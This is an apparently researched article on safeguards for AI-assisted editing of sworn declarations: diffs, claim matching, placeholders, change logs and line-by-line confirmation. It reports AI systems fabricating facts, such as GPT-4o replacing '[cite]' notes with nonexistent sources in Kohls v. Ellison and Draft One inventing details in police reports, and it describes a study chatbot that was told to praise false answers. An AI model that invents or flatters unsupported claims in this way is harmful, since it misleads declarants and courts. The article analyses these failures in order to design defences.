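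Most of these experiments used films, while declarants usually describe their own lives. The evidence on personal memories is mixed. Stille and colleagues cite a study in which people accepted only 10% of altered answers about their own past rule-breaking. In another study, described by Cochran, 63% of participants accepted both altered ratings of their psychological symptoms, and those who did still reported more of these symptoms a week later. This may be because people know whether they did a particular thing but are less certain how often or how badly something happened. If so, the tenant would be more likely to notice "written" than "throughout".

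Altered statements can distort people's memories even of particular events, at least distant ones. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people denied ever having lost their swimming trunks, then saw this on a list of events they had supposedly confirmed. Between 9% and 30% came to falsely remember losing them.

None of the laboratory participants faced a penalty for approving a false statement. A declarant with a case to lose may read more carefully, but real consequences don't guarantee it. Witnesses had signed all 15 of the flawed police statements that Milne and colleagues studied, though they may have noticed some of the errors and let them pass.

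A chatbot can also reinforce a mistake by talking about it. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people footage of an armed robbery and asked most of them five misleading questions. One question mentioned the robbers' car, although they had arrived on foot. On a later test, people who had answered the questions in a plain survey gave false answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 10.8% for people who hadn't been asked the questions. The rate was 36.4% among people questioned by a chatbot that praised and elaborated on their wrong answers, and it was almost the same a week later. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to agree, so the result doesn't show how ordinary assistants behave. But an assistant would be doing something similar if it added a nonexistent letter to a tenant's statement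 and then praised the tenant's written evidence.

Loftus and colleagues report that people are more likely to adopt a false detail after encountering it three times than after encountering it once, so a declarant who asks for five revisions and reads the same invention in each could be more likely to accept it. However, the declarant can usually compare the revisions with the original draft in the chat, which is a large advantage over the participants in these experiments, who had to check the altered text against their memory.

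## How can an assistant find and show every substantive change?

An assistant checking an edit against the original draft has to find every difference and separate those that alter a fact from those that only fix grammar. Lawyers solved part of this problem on paper by making signers mark or list each alteration. Software can now find changed words reliably, but finding changed facts requires judging meaning, which language models still do unevenly.

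### Initialled alterations and deposition corrections

Under the Ministry of Justice rules for England and Wales, a witness must initial each alteration to a witness statement, and both the signer and the official must initial each alteration to an affidavit. Law Gazette's *The essential affidavit survival kit* adds that the official can't bracket several alterations together under one set of initials. Nobody may alter an affidavit after the declarant has sworn it. Correcting an error found later requires a new jurat, and the declarant must swear the affidavit again. An "Accept all" button in an editing program does what the bracketing rule forbids, because one click approves changes that the declarant may never have looked at.

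American procedure requires more when a witness corrects a deposition, which is testimony given under oath before trial while an officer records it. Before the deposition ends, the witness or a party may request a review of the transcript under Rule 30(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The witness has 30 days to review it and sign a statement that lists any changes "in form or substance" and the reasons for them. The officer attaches the changes to the certificate that accompanies the record.

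Courts disagree about how much a witness may change deposition testimony. Some let witnesses fix only typing and transcription errors, and others accept a contradictory answer if the witness gives a persuasive reason. *A Deposition Is Not a Take Home Examination* (2012), a law review comment, describes the strict position as a minority view. In 2023, the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas took the most permissive approach in *Setliff v. ZOCCAM Technologies Inc et al*. Zoccam objected to what it counted as nearly 50 substantive changes by the plaintiff, who explained them with single words such as "clarification" and "correction". The court concluded that the rule on deposition changes allows any change, whether or not the explanation is convincing. As a safeguard, the original answers stay in the record, and the other side can read them out at trial. It can also reopen the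 deposition if the changes make further questions necessary.

The stated reason for each change is the weakest part of this practice, and an AI assistant could easily copy it. "Improved clarity" would fit almost any edit, including one that invents a letter. The permanent original is more useful. An assistant should keep the tenant's first draft and compare every later version with it. If it compares each revision only with the one before, the "written complaints" will show up as new once and then look like the tenant's own text.

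### Comparing the words

Most comparison programs line up the words of two texts and look for the smallest set of changes that turns one into the other. A common measure is the Levenshtein distance, which here is the smallest number of single-word insertions, deletions and substitutions needed.

Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i words of the draft and the first j words of the edited text. Turning i words into nothing takes i deletions, so D(i, 0) = i, and likewise D(0, j) = j. Every other value comes from three neighbours:

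D(i, j) = the smallest of D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1 and D(i−1, j−1) + c

The first option deletes a word, the second inserts one, and the third pairs two words, with c = 0 if they are the same and c = 1 if they differ. The grid below shows the calculation for changing "I told the manager" to "I wrote to the manager".

| | (start) | I | wrote | to | the | manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
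| (start) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| I | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| told | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| the | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| manager | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The bottom right cell gives a distance of 2. The program traces the path with the fewest edits back to the start to recover the steps: keep "I", replace "told" with "wrote", insert "to", and keep "the manager". It then strikes out the old words and colours the new ones.

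This works well for a short phrase, but a longer edit can hide the change that matters. Suppose the assistant had returned a light revision of the tenant's draft: "In the winter the heating was often out. I wrote to the manager a few times. My son became ill." The distance is 8, and six of the eight steps are harmless, such as replacing "heat" with "heating" and "sick" with "ill". The other two change speaking to the manager into writing to the manager. All eight look alike on the screen, and a tenant who has just approved three improvements may approve "wrote to" as another.

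A full rewrite causes a different problem. The tenant's original draft and the stronger version from the earlier example each have 20 words, so the largest possible distance is 20. The distance is 19, ignoring capitals and punctuation. The alignment with the fewest edits keeps only "the" and "my", and it matches the "the" in "the heat" to the one in "the landlord". The program would strike out nearly the whole draft and colour nearly the whole replacement. The display would be accurate, but the tenant would still have to compare two paragraphs by eye.

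*Making Revisions Understandable* (Lan, Zhang and Dragut, 2026), a survey of research on text revision, describes the same weakness in string-matching methods generally. These methods are efficient, but they often confuse edits that differ in meaning and fail to recognise paraphrases or moved text. If the tenant asks for chronological order and the assistant moves a sentence, a simple comparison shows a deletion in one place and an insertion in another, even if the sentence's wording is unchanged.

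### Comparing the claims

To compare the two versions by meaning, the assistant first splits each into claims. The tenant's second sentence, "I told the manager a few times", contains at least three: he complained, he complained to the manager, and he did so a few times. Separating them makes it possible to see when an edit keeps one claim and drops another.

The program then matches the two lists. *Dissecting Atomic Facts* (2025), a study of how people and models split German administrative documents into single facts, describes one way to do this. Software turns each fact into an embedding, scores the similarity between facts, and uses an assignment algorithm to find the best overall set of pairs, then discards pairs whose similarity falls below a threshold. In an edited declaration, unmatched claims would be possible additions or omissions.

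Since embeddings can miss a single "not", the next step is to test whether each claim in a matched pair follows from the other:

- **Unchanged:** each claim follows from the other.
- **Strengthened:** the draft claim follows from the edited one, but the edited one doesn't follow from the draft. Someone with pneumonia is sick, but someone who is sick may not have pneumonia.
- **Weakened:** the edited claim follows from the draft, but not the other way round, as when "I told the manager" becomes "I tried to tell the manager".
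- **Added:** the edited claim has no counterpart in the draft.
- **Dropped:** the draft claim has no counterpart in the edited text.

If an editor changes a date from 3 March to 5 March, neither claim follows from the other, so the program should record one dropped claim and one added claim. Removing an expression of doubt counts as strengthening the claim.

Applied to the full rewrite of the tenant's draft, the method gives this result:

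| Claim in the draft | Claim in the edited text | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The heat was out in the winter. | There was no heat in December and January. | Strengthened |
| It was out a lot. | It was out throughout. | Strengthened |
| I complained. | I complained. | Unchanged |
| I complained a few times. | I complained repeatedly. | Strengthened (borderline) |
| I complained to the manager. | None | Dropped |
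| None | I complained in writing. | Added |
| None | The landlord wilfully refused to provide heat. | Added |
| My son got sick. | My son had pneumonia. | Strengthened |
| None | The lack of heat made him ill. | Added |

The tenant can answer each row from what he knows, which he couldn't do with a page of struck-out words. The missing manager also gets a row.

To find that omission, the program has to match claims in both directions. If it only searches the draft for the source of each claim in the edited text, it will find the letters and the diagnosis but miss the manager. It also has to search the edited text for each claim in the draft.

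The "strengthened" label also needs its own check. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) includes instructions for making scientific sentences claim more than their evidence supports. The editor must not add, remove or alter any factual content, and must keep the length nearly the same. A program that looks only for new facts would miss such an edit, and could also miss an assistant's change from "the heat seemed to be off" to "the heat was off".

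Some rows are debatable. "Repeatedly" sounds stronger than "a few times", but it can describe something that happened only twice, so by strict logic the editor weakened the claim. "Told" usually means speech, so a stricter reader might record the loss of a spoken complaint as well as the addition of a written one. The split into claims is also uncertain. In *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, agreement among both human and model annotators remained highly variable after several rounds of detailed guidelines. Models often merged separate facts or left out conditions. An unnecessary row takes a declarant a few seconds to check, but a declarant can miss an invented detail that shares a row with a true one. The program should therefore split too finely when the right division is unclear.

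### How well models compare two texts

Language models can do the splitting and labelling, but they make more mistakes on some tasks than on others. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models an original text and a copy with some lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The texts were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. Scores combined the share of missing lines that a model found with the share of its reported lines that were actually missing. No model scored above 40% on code.

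Three of the models also looked for inserted lines, scoring about 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on code. Their scores were 56.9% lower on average when they had to find omissions instead. They also did worse when fewer lines were missing, so a single sentence dropped from a declaration may be especially hard to catch. Fu and colleagues suspect that models have trouble attending to a gap because it contains no text. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by 35.7% on average, which fits that explanation.

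These models are now old, and newer ones may do much better, but the difficulty still appeared in August 2026. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested models that check AI-written medical notes against transcripts of the consultations. It measured how often a checker scored a flawed note below the correct version, so 0.5 is chance. Eight checker designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

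Rewording the instructions didn't make the model detect omissions well enough to be useful. Listing the facts in the transcript and then checking whether each was in the note, which is the draft-to-edit half of claim matching, did help. But the version that caught the most found only 36.9% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 6.2% of correct notes. A three-sentence draft should be far easier to check than a medical consultation, but the result is still a reason not to rely on a model alone.

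A plain text comparison marks every omission, such as the deletion of the word "manager". It therefore makes sense to have ordinary software find every altered word and a model sort the alterations into claims. The software can then check that each marked word belongs to some row in the table, and show the declarant any that don't.

The sorting will still contain errors. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) told models to rewrite American consumers' complaints about financial companies in the styles of people of different ages, education and social status, while preserving every fact. Two other models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2, then compared the rewrites with their originals and flagged any factual change that could affect the complaint's outcome.

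Both checkers caught at least 98% of the large factual edits that Priest had planted to test them. Of the ordinary rewrites, Claude flagged 3.3%, GPT-5.2 flagged 11.7%, and both flagged only 1.8%. Their agreement was 0.16 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The flagged changes were mostly to amounts, certainty, responsibility, and events or people. Many of these would matter in a sworn statement, and given the models' disagreement, a clean report from one model is weak evidence that an edit is safe.

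Software can check some facts without a model's judgement. Priest used an exact check on dollar amounts and years, which found differences in 0.3% and 1.0% of the rewrites. Software can check dates, times and names in a declaration the same way, and can show any mismatch even if the model labels the claim unchanged.

More general measures of similarity are poor substitutes. Laban and colleagues tested some on DELEGATE-52, including ratings by GPT 5.4, and found that they explained at most 25% of the variation in the benchmark's own scores.

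### Why the assistant's own summary isn't enough

An assistant often finishes an edit with a short description of what it changed. After rewriting the tenant's draft, it might accurately report that it had made the language more formal and the timeline clearer, but leave out the letters.

Programmers face a similar problem when an AI coding agent submits a change to a project, because the agent's description may not match the code. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) examines these mismatches. However, *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions were consistently close in meaning to their changes, and suggests automated checks to highlight the exceptions.

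A summary can closely resemble the whole edit and still be incomplete, for example if it covers nine changes and omits the tenth. The model may also repeat its original mistake in the summary. If it treated "written complaints" as a paraphrase of "I told the manager", it is unlikely to list the phrase as a new fact. A software comparison of the two versions doesn't depend on how the model interpreted its edits, so it can show changes the summary leaves out.

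### InkSync: warnings, checks and an audit

Laban, Vig and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the Chat*, tested InkSync, an editor in which the model proposes separate edits to the document instead of returning a new draft. Each proposal contains the text to be replaced, its replacement, and a flag for whether the replacement adds new information. If the text to be replaced doesn't appear word for word in the document, InkSync discards the edit.

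The program then aligns the words within each edit by Levenshtein distance and shows the difference in colour, and the writer can accept or dismiss each edit. Because the model is instructed to favour small edits, the writer usually sees much less coloured text than a full rewrite would produce. The model can't change anything outside the proposed edits.

To test the flag, the researchers drew 200 edits at random from more than 12,000, half flagged as new information and half not. They labelled these by hand without seeing the model's answers, and their labels matched 97.5% of the time. The five disagreements were over borderline phrases, such as a promise of a "gastronomic adventure". This is a strong result for GPT-4, a 2023 model, though the edits were to sales emails, where an added restaurant is easier to spot than a missing "I think". The flag also covers only additions, so the format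 doesn't single out an edit that removes the mention of the manager.

In the main test of the safeguards, 35 participants customised emails for a fictional travel agency. The researchers chose destinations that participants probably didn't know well, and told the model to put subtle errors into about half of its suggestions. In one task, participants edited without extra help. In another, InkSync warned them about new information and offered search queries for checking it. In a third, participants audited an email that someone had already edited, with all the surviving AI text highlighted.

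| Safeguards | False edits rejected or caught |
|---|---|
| None | 23.4% |
| Warnings and checking while editing | 43.5% |
| Warnings, checking and a later audit | 73% |

With checking, the share of false edits that participants accepted fell from 76.6% to 56.5%. That is a reduction of about 26%, not the 44% given in the paper's introduction, which is the share of false edits that participants rejected with checking (43.5%, rounded). Participants also appear to have done the task first without warnings, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

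Even with warnings, people let through more than half of the false edits. They received about six suggestions each and checked only about two, although a check took 44 seconds on average. The audit helped a good deal, perhaps because checking was then their only task and didn't interrupt their writing.

Participants rated the safeguards highly on a five-point scale. The warning scored 4.0 for usefulness, the checking process 4.3 for being straightforward, and the audit view 4.2 for helping participants keep track of what needed checking. In a separate study with 52 participants, people found suggestions easier to integrate when InkSync placed them in the document (4.3) than when an ordinary chatbot wrote them in a chat window (3.2). They also felt more in control (4.3 against 3.9). Most of the participants were American office workers who used the tool for a few minutes, so declarants under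 the stress of a lawsuit may feel differently.

The larger difference is that InkSync's users could search the web to check whether a zoo in Malaysia existed, but much of a personal declaration can be checked only against the declarant's memory. The declarant was at least there, whereas InkSync's participants were writing about unfamiliar places. When a warning flags a new fact, the assistant should therefore ask the declarant what happened and leave the new detail out until they answer.

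A friend or lawyer who audits the tenant's declaration can't verify the phone calls, but highlighting helps them decide what to ask. InkSync supports this by recording which characters the user typed and which came from an accepted suggestion. It tracks those characters through later edits, so the highlights remain after the usual coloured markings have gone.

### Tracked changes in current products

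Microsoft Word's AI assistant, Copilot, now uses the feature that has long let people track each other's edits. When Microsoft launched Copilot's Agent Mode in Word in November 2025, it promised in its product roadmap that users could review a summary of changes. In April 2026, Hendrich announced in *Copilot in Word* that Copilot could track changes "when an audit trail is needed", a feature intended for legal, finance and compliance staff. It marked changes to individual words and was at first available only to beta testers on Windows, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft Copilot in Word can now track changes and manage comments*.

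A later notice to administrators, reproduced in itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot in Word*, describes word-level tracking with changes visible by default, which Microsoft planned to release worldwide on Windows and Mac between early June and early July 2026. Neowin's *Microsoft Word's Copilot just got much smarter at handling complex edits* also reports that Copilot's edits are visible by default. The default matters because a declarant who doesn't expect an invented fact has little reason to turn tracking on.

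Microsoft has gone further with its Legal Agent for Word, which reviews contracts. Microsoft says an insertion algorithm applies the edits and a fixed set of rules resolves them, so the model doesn't control every revision directly. A declaration needs a similar arrangement, in which the model proposes a change and predictable software records it.

Tracked changes don't distinguish substantive edits from minor ones, so the tenant would see "written" in the same colour as a corrected comma. They are still much better than a clean new draft in a chat window. A declarant who already has a clean draft can get most of the benefit by running Word's Compare feature on the original and the edited version.

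### What the change log should record

A useful log needs one entry for each decision the declarant has to make. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), which analyses clinicians' corrections to AI-drafted medical summaries, offers a model. It defines an atomic edit as the smallest change made for a single reason. Each entry has a short description, the exact text before and after, and a note on whether the clinical content changed. The "before" field is empty for a pure addition, and the "after" field is empty for a pure deletion.

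A sworn statement needs a few more fields. The log should say where a new detail came from, such as an earlier message or an uploaded lease, and it should record the declarant's decision. As in a deposition correction, it should also give a reason, preferably in the declarant's words. An entry for the tenant might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Text before | "I told the manager a few times." |
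| Text after | "my repeated written complaints" |
| Change | Added: the complaints were in writing |
| Source of the new detail | None found in the draft or the chat |
| Tenant's decision | Refused |
| Tenant's reason | "I only spoke to him in the hallway." |

The same edit also removed the mention of the manager and changed "a few times" to "repeated". Each change needs its own entry, because the tenant may accept "repeated" but want the mention of the manager restored.

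## Do placeholders stop an assistant from inventing details?

A placeholder is meant to stop the assistant from inventing a detail such as "written complaints", which a change log can catch only afterwards. It works if the assistant recognises that a detail is missing and the placeholder stays in the draft until the declarant resolves it, but both conditions have failed in practice.

### Guess, stay vague, ask or leave a gap

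The tenant wrote "In the winter the heat was out a lot" and asked the assistant to make the sentence stronger. Naming a month would help, but the assistant has no information about which month the heat was out.

If the assistant guesses the month, the tenant has to notice the guess and check it, and people miss some false details even in accounts they have just typed. Keeping "in the winter" leaves the sentence true and is often right for a detail nobody will dispute, but the tenant may never learn that the month could matter.

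Asking first is the cleanest option. The tenant answers "When did the heat first fail?" in his own words, before he has seen a suggested answer, which is how the English guidance tells lawyers to proceed. The drawback is that he wanted a draft and got a questionnaire. With placeholders he gets the draft straight away and can see where it is thin:

> In the winter the heating was often out [month the heat first failed, if you remember]. I told the manager [name, if you know it] a few times [in person, by phone, in writing or some other way?]. My son got sick [when, if you remember] [what the illness was and who told you, if anyone did].

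The draft is deliberately written so that three true and complete sentences remain if the tenant deletes all five gaps. If the assistant had written "The heat first failed in [month]", deleting the gap would leave a broken sentence, and the easiest way to fix it would be to type in a month.

The assistant leaves no placeholder for how the cold made the boy ill, because the tenant never claimed in his draft that it did. If the cause matters to the case, the assistant can ask him separately what he knows about why his son got sick.

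### Neutral and leading placeholders

A placeholder can work like a leading question. "[Month the heat first failed, if you remember]" adds no new claim, because the tenant has already said that the heat failed. But he hasn't said that he complained in writing, so "[Dates of each written complaint]" does add one. He may fill in the dates of two conversations without noticing the word "written", and his statement would then include written complaints he never made.

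| Leading placeholder | What it presumes | Neutral placeholder |
|---|---|---|
| [dates of each written complaint] | He wrote, and more than once | [how and when you complained, as far as you remember] |
| [landlord's reason for refusing repairs] | The landlord refused | [what the landlord or manager did about it, if you know] |
| [doctor's diagnosis] | A doctor saw the boy | [what the illness was and who told you, if anyone did] |

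A placeholder may imply only what the declarant has already stated. One that implies more works like the misleading questions in Chan and colleagues' robbery experiment, which led people to give more false answers later.

### Why "I do not remember" must be an acceptable answer

Even a neutral placeholder can do harm if the declarant has to fill it. In experiments on forced confabulation, people watch a film and then have to answer questions about things that never happened in it, guessing if necessary. Many protest that they don't know. Yet a week or more later, some remember their invented answers as part of the film, and this is more likely if an interviewer confirmed the guess. A tenant filling in a form that accepts only a month is in much the same position.

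A witness who can't supply the exact detail needs other ways to resolve a placeholder. An approximate answer, such as "around Christmas", lets them give what they know without claiming more. "I do not remember" can also be a truthful answer, and a court may want to read it in the statement. The witness should be able to delete the placeholder if the detail doesn't matter or never existed. The assistant should enter whatever the witness types word for word, because changing "around Christmas" to "on 25 December" would invent the kind of detail the placeholder was meant to keep out.

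### *Kohls v. Ellison*: a chatbot fills the gap

In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a federal case in Minnesota, an expert witness left gaps to fill in later, and an AI model filled them. Christopher Kohls, who makes parody videos, and Mary Franson, a state legislator, challenged a Minnesota law against election deepfakes (realistic fake recordings of real people). Keith Ellison, the state's attorney general, defended the law with declarations from two experts, including Jeff Hancock, a communication professor at Stanford. Hancock signed his declaration under penalty of perjury, but it cited two articles that don't exist and named the wrong authors for a third.

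Hancock explained the invented articles in a second filing, which Techdirt's *Professor Apologizes For Using Fake AI-Generated Citations* quotes. He had written his main points as bullets in Word, and he sometimes pasted them into OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked it to draft a short paragraph. In two places the bullets included "[cite]", his reminder to add a source later. "GPT-4o must have interpreted my note to myself as a command," he wrote. The model replaced each reminder with an invented source, and he pasted the paragraphs back into Word. He then edited the substance extensively but overlooked the citations because the reminders were gone. He knew the literature well and had co-written one of the articles he meant to cite.

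The model therefore added a falsehood and deleted the placeholder that would have prompted Hancock to return to that spot.

This account is a reconstruction, because Hancock could not remember exactly what he had typed. In Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Plaintiffs' Response Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Keith Ellison's Motion* (2024), opposing counsel pointed out that ChatGPT keeps logs, which would show the prompts and how much he had edited. They also asked why "extensive" editing had missed articles he could never have heard of.

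Opposing counsel, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, also attacked one of the replacement citations. Hancock had cited his own article for his claim that people are more likely to believe deepfake videos than false text. According to the Institute, the article reports that people detect deception about equally well in text, audio and video, and raises the possibility that deepfakes deceive more only as speculation. Hancock read the article as supporting him. Opposing counsel are hardly neutral, but the dispute shows a weakness in the placeholder itself. "[cite]" implies that a supporting source exists, just as "[dates of each written complaint]" implies that there were written complaints. "[Source, if there is one]" would have allowed for the possibility that no source existed.

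Judge Laura Provinzino of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota excluded Hancock's declaration in January 2025 (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs' Motion to Exclude*). She accepted that he had not cited fake sources on purpose and called his explanation plausible. She still found that his citation of fake sources "shatters his credibility with this Court", even if the points they supported were accurate. She was particularly troubled that he normally checks citations in academic articles with reference software but had not done so for a document signed under penalty of perjury. Because she had excluded the declaration, she denied the request to file a corrected version as moot. She also suggested that lawyers may now have to ask witnesses whether they used AI to draft a declaration and how they verified the result.

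The exclusion harmed Hancock more than it harmed Minnesota. The judge refused to block the law the same day because Kohls had no standing to sue and Franson had not shown irreparable harm. In a footnote to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), the judge called the expert opinions "largely irrelevant" to that result. An appeals court upheld the refusal in February 2026 because Franson had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

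### Keeping a gap open through later edits

The assistant could replace a placeholder in the tenant's statement with an invented detail in the same way. He might leave "[month the heat first failed, if you remember]" to fill in later, ask for a shorter version, and get back "the heating was often out from December". An instruction to leave brackets alone would help, but only if the model follows it.

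Counting the gaps is more dependable. Before each edit, ordinary software can replace every gap with a code such as GAP-1 and store the question's wording where the model can't see it. After the edit, the software checks that every code is still there. If the tenant's statement had five gaps and the edited version has only four, the software rejects the edit unless he answered or deleted the missing one. The model could still write "from December" beside an intact code, so the comparison of claims also has to check for new details.

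A declarant working in an ordinary chat window can count the brackets by hand before and after the assistant edits the draft. Searching for "[cite]" at the end, which Techdirt describes as Hancock's usual method, isn't enough because it can't find a marker that the model has removed.

### Draft One: gaps that officers must clear

Axon, an American company that makes police body cameras, has built placeholders into Draft One, a product that turns body camera audio into a draft report. Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* that 326 police agencies are piloting it. Police reports are not always sworn, but under Axon's default wording, an officer who submits one types their name below a statement that it matches their recollection and that they are willing to testify to its accuracy.

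Draft One works from body camera audio, so it needs to leave gaps for details the audio doesn't contain. A deputy police chief in Anchorage, quoted by the digital rights group EFF, said that if officers saw something but didn't say it, "the body cam isn't going to know that". Draft One marks these gaps with bracketed instructions that begin with the word INSERT.

A sample draft report of a routine traffic stop in Axon's *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives* has seven placeholders. Some are neutral, such as "[INSERT any checks or verifications performed on the license]", which allows for the possibility that the officer made no checks. Others are leading. "[INSERT justification for issuing a warning instead of a citation]" is worded as if the officer had a justification in mind during the stop, which encourages the officer to come up with one later while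 writing the report.

According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), anyone who tries to submit a report with an INSERT statement still in it gets an error message. Kulkarni and colleagues, most of whom work for Axon, write that officers must edit every one of these gaps before they can go on, and that this gives them an incentive to read the whole draft.

But officers can satisfy the requirement by deleting the placeholders, so the lock guarantees that no brackets remain, not that anyone supplied the missing facts. EFF reported in 2025 that officers can delete them quickly, and the product listing *Axon Draft One* presents removal as one of two acceptable ways to edit a placeholder. The user guide's rules for an optional setting also indicate that officers can remove placeholders. The setting lets a police department require officers to change between 10% and 40% of the words in a draft,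 and removing an INSERT statement doesn't count towards that figure, while replacing it with new text does.

Officers should be able to delete a placeholder, since they may have nothing to add. But a deleted placeholder looks the same whether the officer made no checks, forgot them or was in a hurry. A tool for sworn statements could ask for a one-click reason, such as "didn't happen", "don't remember" or "not relevant", and record it in the change log.

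The minimum-change setting would work badly for a sworn statement because it requires edits even when the draft is already right. Removing or moving ordinary words counts as a change, so an officer with a 400-word draft can meet a 20% threshold by cutting 80 accurate words.

Departments can also have Draft One plant absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of highly trained squirrels, and block the report until the officer removes them. This shows whether somebody looked at the page, but not whether they checked details such as the speed limit. Axon's chief executive admitted that the feature had received "not-great feedback" from police agencies, according to the ACLU (2024), an American civil liberties group. According to EFF, a bug also let officers get around Draft One's safeguards on at least three occasions.

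The May 2026 edition of the Axon guide describes a step that comes closer to asking first. Before drafting, Draft One analyses the transcript and lists details that the officer could add, with a text box for each. Because the officer answers before seeing a draft, its wording can't influence the reply. However, the officer can skip the step, and the guide tells officers not to worry about their wording because Draft One will polish it. The program doesn't store what they type. With a sworn statement, the assistant should instead insert the declarant's answers word for word and keep the original.

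### What studies of Draft One measured

Most published research on Draft One concerns speed and writing quality. Officers told Kulkarni and colleagues that the tool saved them about 22 minutes per report, or 42% of their usual writing time. *No Man's Hand* (2024), a preregistered randomised trial, found no improvement in writing speed. The trial is better evidence because it measured the time instead of asking officers to estimate it.

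In its quality study, Axon asked 24 outside experts to rate finished reports from 1 to 5, without telling them which ones officers had drafted with AI.

| Quality rated | Officer only | With Draft One |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 3.73 | 3.83 |
| Neutrality | 4.12 | 4.13 |
| Objectivity | 4.11 | 4.12 |
| Terminology | 3.97 | 4.20 |
| Coherence | 3.75 | 4.05 |

Only the differences in terminology and coherence were statistically significant. Kulkarni and colleagues describe the sample as 113 pairs of reports, but Axon's own account gives 59 reports in each group, each rated by two experts. The 113 therefore appears to count ratings, which would make the sample about half as large as they describe.

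The study also did not measure accuracy. Its completeness score was higher for reports with specific details, so an officer could have raised it by filling a gap with a plausible but invented detail.

In a later experiment, 92 senior officers rated the accuracy of 80 reports, 20 of which officers had drafted with Draft One, according to the ACLU of North Dakota. The reviewers could not tell which reports involved AI, but they rated those reports significantly lower for accuracy (p = .038; Davis Vanguard, *ACLU Study Reveals AI Police Reports Undermine Accuracy*, 2026). This is modest evidence because they also rated several other qualities, which showed no reliable difference. In addition, a reviewer who has only the report can judge only whether it seems accurate.

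In *From Weapons to Events*, Mustafa and Husain (2026) similarly complain that researchers have judged AI tools for police recordings in general by adoption and time saved, without checking whether the output is correct. These results don't show how often officers fill a placeholder truthfully, fill it with a guess, or delete it. To find out, researchers would need events whose facts are known, including some facts the officer had no chance to observe.

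### Invented details where there is no gap

A model inserts a placeholder only where it detects that something is missing, and the worst inventions occur where it doesn't. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) gives the example of a statement that a language model generated from an interview. The statement described a woman as being "of average height and brown hair", though nobody had described her. A good assistant would have written "[description of the woman, if you can give one]" or left the description out.

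Criminal Legal News' *Generative Suspicion* reports that prosecutors in King County, Washington, found in 2024 that Draft One had placed an officer at a crime scene where he had not been. The prosecutors stopped accepting police narratives written with AI assistance.

In Heber City, Utah, Draft One generated a police report stating that an officer had turned into a frog. It had picked up the sound of a Disney film playing in the background, according to OECD's *AI Police Report Error Claims Officer Turned Into Frog in Utah* (2026). No placeholder could have prevented this, because no detail was missing. The film's words were on the recording, and the software included them as part of the incident. Anyone would notice the frog, but a line about a man with a knife from a television drama could pass for evidence. A chatbot could similarly add a neighbour's claims to a tenant's statement if the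 tenant had uploaded the neighbour's complaint along with his own notes.

Newer systems that also analyse the video still report things that didn't happen. Mustafa and Husain tested four of them on 27 British police recordings. Of the events reported by the system that did best on most measures, 13.6% had no support in the footage. It also attributed 27.7% of utterances to the wrong speaker. The recordings were often difficult and the researchers call the set a stress test, so these are not rates for everyday use.

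Placeholders might even make invented details harder to notice. Ferguson (2025), in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, describes officers who "fill in the blanks of a few facts" and submit the result. Someone who works from bracket to bracket may treat the text in between as finished. Axon expects placeholders to encourage careful reading instead, but its published ratings don't show which happens more often.

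The assistant therefore needs a second way to decide where gaps belong. If it writes "my repeated written complaints", the software can compare this with the tenant's draft, label "in writing" as an added claim, and replace it with the neutral question "[in person, by phone, in writing or some other way?]". This catches inventions that the model failed to identify, as long as the comparison finds them. It wouldn't have caught the frog, which had a source, so the assistant should also ask the declarant about any detail taken from an uploaded file or recording.

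### Guessed answers and leftover brackets

Comparing texts won't reveal whether the declarant filled in a placeholder from memory or guessed. The tenant may type "December" because the bracket annoys him, or tell the assistant to pick a likely month. The assistant can make guessing less tempting by accepting "around Christmas" as readily as a date, and by suggesting that he check his phone or heating bills. Locks like Draft One's encourage guessing if typing something plausible is the quickest way past them.

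Placeholders can also remain in the signed document. Word doesn't stop anyone from signing text pasted from a chat window with blanks unfilled, so a tenant in a hurry may sign a statement that still contains "[name, if you know it]". That looks careless, and somebody else could fill the blank after he has signed. But the judge and the other side can see that something is missing, whereas Hancock's declaration looked complete. An assistant that prepares the final copy should not add the signature block until the declarant has resolved every placeholder with an answer, an approximation, "I do not remember" or a deletion.

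## Does confirming a statement line by line work?

Even after the declarant has resolved every placeholder, the surrounding text may still contain claims they never made. Line-by-line confirmation can catch these by asking the declarant about each claim separately. It is the most demanding of the four safeguards, and it fails if the declarant answers "yes" 60 times without thinking. The closest evidence on how often that happens comes from students, writers, doctors and programmers who had to approve an AI system's work.

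### The procedure

The assistant works from the matched list of claims in the draft and the edited text. For each event in the statement, it goes through five steps:

1. Before showing the edit, it asks an open question, such as "What did you do about the heat?", and saves the answer word for word.
2. It shows one claim from the edited text beside the declarant's original words. If nothing in the draft corresponds to the claim, the space for the original stays empty.
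3. It asks "Is this true?" and offers four answers: "yes", "no", "unsure" and "not what I said".
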